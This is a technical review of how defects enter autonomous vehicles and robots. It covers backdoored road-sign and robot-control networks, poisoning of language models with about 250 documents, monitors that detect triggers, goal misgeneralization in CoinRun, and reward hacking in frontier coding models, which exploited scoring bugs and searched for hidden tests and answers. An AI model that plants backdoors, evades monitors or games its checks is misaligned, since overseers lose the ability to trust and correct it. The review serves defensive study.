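For the outsourced setting, the group acted as a dishonest training service. They used a network that finds road signs in images from a car's camera and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added copies of images to the 8,612-image dataset in which a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, covered part of a stop sign, and they labelled these signs as speed limits.

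| Trigger | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The overall accuracy would have satisfied most buyers. On speed-limit signs, however, the network with the bomb trigger was 12 percentage points less accurate than the network without a backdoor. A buyer with a separate accuracy requirement for each class might have noticed this, but a developer who outsources training usually has no clean network to compare with.

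Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph can't show how reliable the trigger would be at other distances and angles, but it does show that the trigger can work outside the dataset. (Someone who alters signs to fool an honest network has to search for a pattern that happens to work, whereas the planter of a backdoor picks the pattern in advance.)

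To test the reused-model setting, the group retrained the final layers of a backdoored network for American signs on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, accuracy was 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% with the trigger, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form. The 25% fall in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, which scored 45.1% with the trigger but also lost accuracy on clean signs.

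### Why the hidden rule costs so little accuracy

In the poisoned dataset, plain stop signs have the label "stop" and stop signs with a sticker have the label "speed limit". These labels don't contradict each other, because the sticker distinguishes the two groups of images. The network can fit both by learning to recognize stop signs and to label them "speed limit" when the sticker is present.

Gu and colleagues compare a backdoored network to two networks running in parallel. One classifies the sign, the other detects only the trigger, and a final step lets the second override the first. A single ordinary network has enough spare capacity to do both jobs. In their road-sign networks, they found clusters of internal units that responded only when the trigger was present. These units stay inactive on a clean image, so the output is nearly always the same as that of a network without the backdoor.

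Testing a model on correctly labelled data reveals the effects of a consistent labelling mistake, such as marking half-hidden pedestrians as background, but it usually misses a backdoor, which mainly affects images that contain its trigger.

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

Suppose the trigger is a particular 5-by-5 block of black and white pixels in one corner of the image. There are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible blocks. If the pixels in that corner were random, a set of 10,000 test images would have about one chance in 3,400 of containing the trigger.

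Real images aren't random, and a yellow sticker is much more likely to appear in one by accident than a particular block of pixels. If a fraction *p* of stop signs happen to carry the trigger, the chance that *n* test images all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million and *n* is 10,000, that chance is 99%. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the tester needs roughly 3/*p* images, or three million. One image with the trigger would add one wrong answer to the roughly 300,000 that a 90% accurate network would give anyway.

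An attacker can make the trigger rarer still by combining two conditions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of attacks on robot models, describes a backdoor called DropVLA that needs both a visual patch and particular words in the robot's instructions. If each appeared by chance in one run in 10,000, independently of the other, both would appear in one run in 100 million.

A backdoor can therefore go unnoticed for years after training. An accuracy test on clean images could not find it, and more images of the same kind would hardly help. The real chances to find it come earlier, and the first of them depends on what the buyer receives. If the supplier delivers images and labels, someone checking them during data management could see stop signs labelled as speed limits. If a training service adds the altered images itself, the buyer's own dataset is clean and the buyer never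 sees the poisoned one, so the earliest opportunity is inspection of the finished network.

### How much poison an attack needs

Checking data by hand is practical only if the poisoned share is large enough to find. In a BadNets experiment on handwritten digits, the attack worked when altered images made up 10% of the training set. Studies of language models have usually assumed a much smaller share, but still a fixed percentage. Under that assumption, an attacker needs more poisoned examples as datasets grow.

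Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this assumption was wrong for the models they tested. The group, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received proportionally more text, as is normal practice. The group mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to train the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

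The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models, which were trained on the usual amount. They were 0.00016% for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The group found the same pattern when they adapted existing models with a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

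The study's largest model is small by current standards. Gibberish is also simple to learn, so more complicated behaviour may take more samples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that language models normally receive before release. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

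There is no reason to expect the number 250 to apply to camera images, but a fleet operator still shouldn't count on diluting poisoned data by collecting more clean data.

Random checks also become impractical at such low rates. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, inspecting 300 items at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item. At 0.00016%, the same chance requires inspecting about 1.9 million documents, assuming poisoned and clean documents are about the same length.

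### Backdoors in robot control models

Since 2025, researchers have planted backdoors in vision-language-action models, which are single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into a robot's movements. Like a pure end-to-end driving model, they may not produce a list of detected objects for an engineer to check. Developers train them on demonstrations (recordings of a robot doing the task correctly) and often start from a base model that someone else trained.

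*BadVLA* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls the training. In simulation, its backdoored versions of the open-source model OpenVLA completed 93% to 100% of their tasks when no trigger was present, about the same as models without a backdoor. When a trigger (a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick) appeared in view, they completed at most 5%.

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, redirected robots to a different goal by planting physical objects in the training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, poisoned 4% of the demonstrations so that an object and a code word together set off a chosen sequence of movements. The robot carried out this sequence in 58% of simulated trials, averaged over three models, and in 50% of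 trials with a real arm. Without the trigger, the real arm succeeded at its ordinary tasks only 60% of the time, so an owner used to its failures might not suspect an attack.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, reduced the share of poisoned demonstrations to 1%. For each of the four tasks on a real arm, the training data contained 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The robots reached the attacker's goal in 78% of simulated trials and in 46 of 80 real ones. However, the attacker in this study also controls how the model learns from the demonstrations, so the result doesn't apply to someone who only supplies data.

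The same study also tested two earlier attacks that use ordinary training on mixed data, which is closer to what a data supplier could do. The robots reached the attacker's goal in only 8% to 18% of simulated trials, depending on the attack and the model. But they failed at their assigned task in 70% to 94% of trials, which could be harmful enough in a car or a boat.

A conventional acceptance test would have been unlikely to distinguish the backdoored arm from a clean one. Without the trigger, the backdoored arm succeeded in 48 of 80 trials and the clean arm in 50.

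Retraining a base model on a developer's own clean data may not remove a backdoor. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survives such retraining, but *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) found that the BadVLA backdoor mostly did not. The later study's own backdoor, which was designed to persist, lasted much better. The table gives each attack's success rate after clean retraining.

| Backdoor | LIBERO simulator | SimplerEnv simulator | Real robot |
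|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 31.7% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| *Inject Once Survive Later* | 95.3% | 91.7% | 79.8% |

The people who made this comparison had an interest in the newer attack doing well. Even so, a model has a serious defect if an attack still works a third of the time after retraining. The experiments used robots handling objects, mostly in simulation, so they are only indirect evidence about vehicles.

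### Checks when data and models arrive

Governments have begun to give specific advice on outside data and models. In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) issued a revised and expanded version of its guidance with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, states that preventing data problems is often more effective than detecting them. It also states that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it describes no specific cases, whether in robots, vehicles or other systems.

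The guidance recommends digital signatures for data and models. A publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. The buyer recomputes the hash and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature. This detects tampering between publisher and buyer. As NCSC-NZ points out, it can't detect changes made before publication, so a backdoored model signed by its publisher will pass the check.

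Signatures and hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository with 39 models, and found 22 linked model pages that gave no hash. For another model, the published hash didn't match the file, but none of the page's 24 comments mentioned it. The cause was probably an innocent update, but a malicious replacement would have produced the same mismatch.

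Provenance records go further back than signatures, showing where each item came from and who has changed it since. A related document, the AI bill of materials, lists a model's components, including the sources of its training data. According to NCSC-NZ, tools that would show every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development. Any record also depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in, and even a complete and accurate one does not rule out poisoning, because a poisoned image can come from a reputable source.

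Good provenance records may be more useful after a poisoned dataset is discovered than before. They let an operator look up which models were trained on the dataset and which vehicles run those models, instead of having to treat the whole fleet as suspect.

The guidance also tells organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and test them before use. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists this among the main additions to the March edition. Another recommendation is to use file formats that store only a model's numbers, which stops an attacker from hiding a malicious program in the file. These formats offer no protection when the numbers themselves contain the backdoor. (Vulnerable software packages are a separate problem, with their own checks.)

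Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance* describes separate advice from a coalition that includes the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA. This advice follows the lifecycle more explicitly, covering planning, data collection, model building and operational monitoring.

### Inspection before acceptance

A person can inspect all of a small dataset, such as the 202 demonstrations per task in the real-arm experiment by Huang and colleagues. In the two poisoned demonstrations, the arm moves a blue cup that the instruction doesn't mention. Watching every demonstration is probably the easiest effective defence in any of these experiments, but it requires access to the demonstrations, which the buyer of a finished model may not have.

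Larger datasets need automatic filters that look for unusual items or for labels that don't fit the images. These filters work only if the poisoned items look suspicious. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a language model learned an attacker's response to a prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training text.

Engineers can inspect a model for backdoors without having its training data. One approach searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for many different images. Such a pattern could be a trigger, but networks without backdoors also have patterns that cause errors. The search is harder for a robot model, because there is no fixed wrong answer to look for, and even harder if the trigger combines an object with words.

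Gu and colleagues suggest examining the parts of a network that never become active during validation, since a trigger detector may be among them. Neuron coverage, one of the acquisition metrics on Ellis and colleagues' map, could identify these parts. Low coverage wouldn't prove an attack, because the test images may not have activated some units that do useful work. An attacker can also spread the backdoor over units that the ordinary task needs.

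NCSC-NZ suggests pruning a model, which means removing some of its units, or retraining it before use. Both can disrupt a backdoor, but they often reduce the model's performance. In one of the simulated tests by Huang and colleagues, 5,000 steps of retraining on clean data reduced the attack's success only from 86% to 73%, and success at ordinary tasks fell from 95% to 90%.

Another recommendation is to train several models on different data and compare them. But on clean test images, the outputs of a backdoored model will mostly match those of a model without a backdoor. The outputs will differ when the trigger appears, so the method is more useful if the models keep running side by side in operation, which takes more computing power. The method also fails if the datasets share a poisoned source.

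A developer who has the training data and build instructions may be able to rebuild the model and check whether the result matches the one supplied. This can expose a dishonest training service, but having to repeat all the training defeats the purpose of outsourcing it. If the data were already poisoned, the rebuilt model will contain the same backdoor.

### Monitoring in operation

The attack works only if its trigger appears during operation, so a monitor can look for the trigger, but recognising it in time is difficult. Li and colleagues tested several simple defences on a backdoored OpenVLA model. Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 75% of simulated trials. Adding random noise to the images made no real difference. Using a language model to screen the instructions for suspicious wording reduced the success rate to 55%. Adding a protective sentence before every instruction reduced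 it to zero, but the robot then also failed at all its ordinary tasks.

*When Attention Betrays* (2026) proposes masking suspicious regions of the image and rebuilding them without the trigger. It reports that this greatly reduces attack success without retraining the model. Rebuilding the image would not remove a trigger made only of words, however, and word-only triggers worked better on average than visual ones in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

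*TMT* (2026) monitors the model's internal signals instead. The detector uses runs without a trigger to learn what these signals normally look like, both where images and instructions enter the main network and as they pass from one layer to the next. It raises an alarm if either kind of signal departs too far from normal. The researchers trained it on three simulated tasks and tested it on others, because a useful monitor must distinguish an attack from an unfamiliar but legitimate task.

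| Backdoor | Effect on the robot | Triggered runs detected | False alarms in ordinary runs | Best detection rate among ten other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Disrupts the task | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pursues another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 42.9%, with as many false alarms |
| DropVLA | Opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 26.0% |

The redirected robot is hard to catch because each of its movements, such as reaching for an object or opening the gripper, is normal, and only the goal is wrong. Monitors designed to detect clumsy or erratic behaviour therefore tend to miss it. In a small trial on a real arm, *TMT* caught every triggered run without a false alarm, but so did an older general-purpose novelty detector.

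These results are promising but probably too favourable. The paper calls the comparison post hoc. More importantly, the detector has two parts, and the one that follows signals between layers selects which layers to watch only after the other has flagged an attack on a familiar task. On unfamiliar tasks, that other part, which needs no earlier attack, caught only 15% of DropVLA's triggered runs. The 73.6% figure therefore applies only after a robot's backdoor has gone off at least once, and one success may be enough for an attacker.

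False alarms are a bigger problem than they look from the percentages, because attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains the trigger that Zhou and colleagues used. At the rates in the table, 10,000 runs would produce an average of about 857 false alarms and less than one real one, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. An operator who stopped the robot at every alarm would soon switch the monitor off.

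An alarm also needs a safe response. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops suddenly in traffic may cause a collision. Designers can make a car less dependent on alarms by giving its planner a second source of information. For example, if the stored map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can slow down even when the camera network classifies the sign as a speed limit. This works even if nobody detects the attack, as long as the map is up to date and the attacker hasn't corrupted it too.

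A backdoor is much easier to repair once someone has found its trigger. *TMT* retrained each backdoored model to respond to scenes containing the trigger as it had responded to the same scenes without it. With the trigger present, success at the original tasks rose from almost zero to 92–96%, and performance without the trigger hardly changed. The method needs examples that contain the trigger, so it can't repair a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

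## Training objectives: agents that learned the wrong goal

Training can produce the wrong behaviour even when nobody has tampered with the data. The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. Sometimes the designers write a reward that favours something other than what they want. In other cases the reward is right, but the agent learns a different goal because pursuing it produced just as much reward during training. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that the program wants anything.

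### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

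The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

Designers often add rewards along the way, because an agent rewarded only at the finish may never reach it by trial and error. DeepMind (2020) explains that these extra rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward gives the agent points for getting nearer to the finish and deducts the same number for moving away, so a full circle adds nothing to its score, whereas the boat gained points from its targets on every lap.

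The defect entered when OpenAI chose the score as the reward. Checking the score couldn't reveal the defect, because the score was excellent, but counting finished races would have exposed it immediately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that engineers routinely log such measures of the real task separately from the training reward.

### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied an agent whose reward was correct. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

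The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that only made random rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because anything heading right often runs into the coin by accident. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may just reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

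In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, and the agent's score hardly changed. The coin may have slightly influenced the original agent, which missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated that an agent unable to see it would.

The original group also let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. An engineer who inferred the goal from the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall, when its behaviour was to move right.

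Varying the coin's position in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation helped further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) summarised the work on a web forum, where a commenter read its chart as showing that the 2% variation cut such failures to a third. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them everywhere.

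But 2% is not always enough for other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried ordinary training on three maze games. In two of them, agents kept learning the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough.

### Why training returns can't separate the two goals

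A policy, written π, gives an action *a* = π(*s*) for each state *s*. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to taking that action in that state. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted less. Training searches for a policy with a high average return.

A simplified version of CoinRun has two states, and the agent makes one move. The agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with the coin on its right in state *s*₁ and on its left in state *s*₂. *R* rewards reaching the coin, and *R*′ rewards moving right.

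| State | Action | *R* (reach the coin) | *R*′ (move right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁, coin on the right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| *s*₁, coin on the right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| *s*₂, coin on the left | Right | 0 | 1 |
| *s*₂, coin on the left | Left | 1 | 0 |

The policy π_coin goes right in *s*₁ and left in *s*₂, while π_right goes right in both. If every training level is *s*₁, both policies earn a return of 1 every time. Exploring doesn't help, because moving left earns 0 under both rewards. The training record would be identical if the engineers had rewarded moving right, so the agent can't tell from the returns which goal they meant.

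The outcome then depends on which goal the network learns more easily, and partly on chance. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right is easier to learn than finding the coin. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of more than 1,000 agents, found that repeating the same training with a different random seed could change which feature of an object an agent pursued. Testing one agent is therefore weak evidence of how another agent trained the same way will behave.

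Now suppose a share α of the training levels are *s*₂. The average return of π_coin is still 1, but that of π_right falls to 1 − α, which is 0.98 when α = 2%. Training seldom finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at π_right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that the wrong goal can survive training but not that it will.

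### How the defect escapes verification

π_right passes every test level that comes from the same source as the training levels, however many there are. The CoinRun layouts varied in almost everything except the position of the coin, even though the game suite was created to study how well agents cope with new levels. A held-out test could have missed the gaps in TaxiNet's image data in the same way.

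A better check is to remove the thing the agent is meant to pursue. If engineers hide the coin on ordinary training levels and the agent does just as well, it isn't using the coin. They don't have to guess what it has learned instead. They can also list the features that always accompany success in training and build test levels that separate them, but they may not think of the right feature.

After a failure, investigators can help identify the defect by calculating how much training reward the agent earned in the failed run. The boat earned a lot while behaving badly, so its reward was wrong. The CoinRun agent earned nothing when it ran past the coin, which points to the training levels. Its defect therefore entered when the researchers chose those levels, which is part of data management.

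A low reward can also mean that the agent has stopped functioning sensibly. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. It got stuck when they turned its view upside down, but when they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed competently and collected repeated penalties. It would have scored higher by doing nothing, so a capable agent with the wrong goal can be more dangerous than one that no longer functions sensibly.

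### Reward gaming in frontier models

The boat is an old example, but much stronger systems also exploit faulty rewards. Developers train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that some models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code even though they could recognise that users would not want this.

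Telling a model not to game its reward may have little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR figures in which a model gamed the reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 70% when told not to "reward hack", and 95% when asked to use methods the designer probably intended.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models and found that some that rarely gamed standard tasks gamed harder versions more often. Finding no gaming on easy acceptance tests is therefore poor evidence that a model won't game difficult work. It is less clear whether more capable models game more, and Rogero cites studies with conflicting results.

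In November 2026, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the program. Gui attributes this to training environments that did leak answers. If that is right, both defects were involved, because training rewarded the models for finding answers and they kept looking where this earned no reward. The behaviour is clear, but its origin in training is harder to establish from the outside.

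A small flaw in a checker can ruin training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers because of the word "python", and the model's true success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A checker's average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends on whether the agent can find an error and exploit it reliably.

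### What transfers to vehicles and robots

The two-state argument applies to any system trained on a score, but the percentages from games and coding tasks don't carry over to vehicles. Evidence of wrong rewards in driving comes mainly from simulation. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a high reward for speed produced cars that only accelerated and soon crashed. After the researchers reduced that reward, the cars changed lanes endlessly until a reward for driving in the rightmost lane ended the behavior. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents trained only with collision penalties learned to barely move.

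Anyone watching can see these failures, but a sensor fault can cause a less visible one, because a robot's reward often depends on its own measurements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates a legged robot whose motion sensor malfunctions under strong contact forces and inflates the reward. An ordinary learning program trained with the inflated reward did worse at the real task than one trained without the inflation.

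*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers eight sanity checks for rewards and applies them to 19 driving papers, finding several common problems. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It describes one of the checks, whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour, as impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

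Developers can also examine what the trained agent attends to. In simulations based on real driving scenarios, *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) found that attention to the planned route differed by a factor of two between reward designs. Examining attention could reveal that an agent neglects something important, but the misleading critic in CoinRun is a reason not to rely on internal signals alone.

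There is less evidence that vehicles learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Uber's crash in Tempe, which Armstrong and colleagues cite, is a poor example because the software's design omitted a goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Training had not substituted another goal. Shah and colleagues describe a closer parallel, an image classifier that learned to recognise snow instead of wolves because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. A pedestrian detector could come to depend on crosswalk markings in the same way. For agents that choose their own actions, the demonstrations discussed here come from games, other simulations and software, not from vehicles on roads.

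### Demonstration, intervention and ranking

The map by Ellis and colleagues includes three ways of learning from people, which are mainly remedies for wrong rewards. OpenAI suggested using demonstrations for the boat, since nearly all human players would try to finish the race, and thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. These methods would help much less with CoinRun.

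A person demonstrating how to play the original training levels would run right and take the coin, which fits both goals. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights by studying the past choices of a traveller, Alice. She dislikes cost (a weight of −1), stops (−5) and night flights (−3). The assistant happens to learn weights of 1 for cost, −5 for stops and 2 for night flights, as if she enjoyed expensive night flights.

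| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights select the flight that Alice chose. The mistake appears only when several non-stop flights are available and the assistant books the most expensive one at night. Similarly, if a self-driving car learned from human drivers who always stopped at red lights behind other stopping cars, it might learn to copy the car in front.

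Intervention has a related weakness. A supervisor watching the CoinRun agent in training would have no reason to take over, because the agent behaves correctly on every training level. Intervention is more useful in trials under new conditions, but by then the defect has already escaped verification. Intervention also depends on an attentive supervisor, which Uber could not rely on in Tempe.

With ranking, people compare the agent's attempts, and engineers train a reward model to predict which attempts people prefer. The agent then learns from the reward model's scores. This would probably have corrected the boat's behavior, because people would rank a finished race above endless circling. But the reward model is also learned, and it has its own defects.

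An agent can learn the wrong goal when the people judging it can't see clearly what it did. Rogero describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but fooled a human observer by hovering in front of it. Agents can also learn the wrong goal from accidental patterns in people's judgements. For instance, a reward model may associate length with quality, so that a language model learns to give long explanations. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents exploit such patterns, raising their scores while their real performance gets worse.

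Defects in a reward model can also spread to later versions of a system. According to Rogero, OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train new models, which also mentioned goblins too often. A robot developer who uses rankings should therefore check them as carefully as image labels and record which versions of the robot were trained on them.

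Human judgement is most valuable where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins, without reward. Their program produced two candidate goals, and a person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one game and a company's proprietary algorithm.

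Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for revealing situations automatically using regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return. In the corridor example, π_right has a regret of 0 in *s*₁ and 1 in *s*₂, so a program that selects high-regret levels will keep presenting *s*₂ until the policy changes. In one maze game, training on levels selected this way worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the two goals, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. In another game, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the best possible return were poor.

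The method also needs a simulator that can produce levels that reveal the wrong goal, and a reward that is still correct in those levels. It would not have helped with OpenAI's boat, because circling the lagoon earned a high return under the reward OpenAI had chosen.

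## Code and integration: bugs in Apollo and Autoware

A driving system with good training data and a sensible reward can still fail because a programmer typed the wrong variable name. Even a car that relies heavily on trained networks needs a lot of ordinary code to read its sensors, pass messages between modules and turn the wheel. Most companies keep the bugs in this code private, but the developers of Apollo and Autoware work in public, so anyone can read their bug reports and fixes.

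### The 499 bugs

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, searched the two projects' records up to July 2019. Apollo then had about 345,000 lines of code and Autoware about 179,000. The group looked for accepted code changes whose title or tags contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and found 766. Two researchers independently read each change and the discussion around it, recorded the cause, symptom and component, and then settled their disagreements. This left 243 bugs in Apollo and 256 in Autoware. (The Autoware figure includes duplicates. Without them it is 211.)

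| Root cause | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm implemented wrongly | 139 | 27.9% |
| Wrong configuration | 136 | 27.3% |
| Wrong documentation | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wrong value assigned to a variable | 47 | 9.4% |
| Wrong condition | 30 | 6.0% |
| Wrong calculation or number | 29 | 5.8% |
| Missing check | 20 | 4.0% |
| Misuse of memory | 15 | 3.0% |
| Everything else | 34 | 6.8% |

Many of these bugs could not hurt anyone. For example, 79 of the 136 configuration bugs stopped the software from building, so it could not run in a car. The most common symptoms were build errors (81), logic errors with no immediate effect (57) and software crashes (53). But 140 bugs, or 28%, directly affected driving, most often the car's speed, trajectory or position in the lane.

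Planning had the most bugs (135), followed by perception (83) and localization (57). Planning also accounted for 90 of the 140 driving bugs. Object detection, the part of perception most likely to contain trained networks, had 55 bugs, but 28 of those were crashes or build errors.

None of the categories covers badly trained models, but the study may have overlooked them. Retraining a network replaces a file of numbers, which a search for corrected code can easily miss. Apollo had 100 driving bugs and Autoware 40, but Garcia and colleagues point out that Apollo's developers may have concentrated on finding such bugs. Only six bugs involved concurrency, the coordination of tasks that run at the same time. The group infers that concurrency bugs are probably rare, but they are also hard to reproduce, and the study counted only fixed bugs, so it may have missed some.

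*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to November 2023 and classified 1,331 bug fixes. Path planning accounted for 22.9% of them, the flow of data through the program for 13.6%, and the integration of modules for 6.5%. The last figure is probably too low, because it includes only fixes that changed a single file, and a mismatch between two modules often requires changes to both. Connection problems make up a larger share of bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a study of 235 openpilot bugs in which 31% concerned the interface with different car models.

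### Two cardboard boxes

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw in Apollo 5.0 in which one line of code leaves the car stationary. The line sets the variable obstacle_lat_buffer to 0.4, which requires the planner to keep 0.4 metres between the car and any stationary object beside it.

Suppose the car is on a single-lane road 2.7 metres wide, the minimum for an urban lane, with a cardboard box just outside each edge.

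1. Perception detects both boxes and reports their positions correctly.
2. The planner starts with the full width of the lane and moves each limit 0.4 metres away from the nearest box. This leaves 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres.
3. The planner compares this with the width of the car, which is 2.11 metres. Because 1.9 is smaller, it marks the lane as blocked.
4. The planner decides to stop, and the control module brakes as instructed.
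5. The boxes don't move, so the planner keeps reaching the same answer and the car stays where it is.

The lane is empty throughout, and the car would fit between the boxes with about 0.3 metres to spare on each side.

The faulty rule has no effect on most streets. A single box leaves 2.3 metres, which is enough room. A pair of boxes beside a 2.7-metre lane triggers the rule only if their distances from the lane add up to less than 21 centimetres. Ordinary road tests might never produce this arrangement, but someone who wants to block a street could set it up in a minute. Autoware had a similar flaw with a margin of 1.2 metres. In a simulation, it stopped about 10 metres before two boxes and was still stopped half an hour later.

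A margin of 0.4 metres is a sensible preference, but it should not have been an absolute limit with no rule for what the car should do when it has slightly less room. A human driver would slow down and go through. The flaw therefore entered during design, or possibly in the requirements, and outside researchers found it after release. A reviewer could have found it much earlier by subtracting two margins from the width of the narrowest lane in the operational domain. This calculation is as simple as the stopping-distance one for Uber's braking rules.

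Wan and colleagues found the flaw by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it misbehave. Most fuzzers look for software crashes, but Apollo was running normally when it made this decision, so the group had to define misbehaviour with rules such as "stationary objects completely off the road must not stop the car". Their tool, PlanFuzz, placed objects that met the conditions in these rules and measured how close the planner's code came to a decision to stop.

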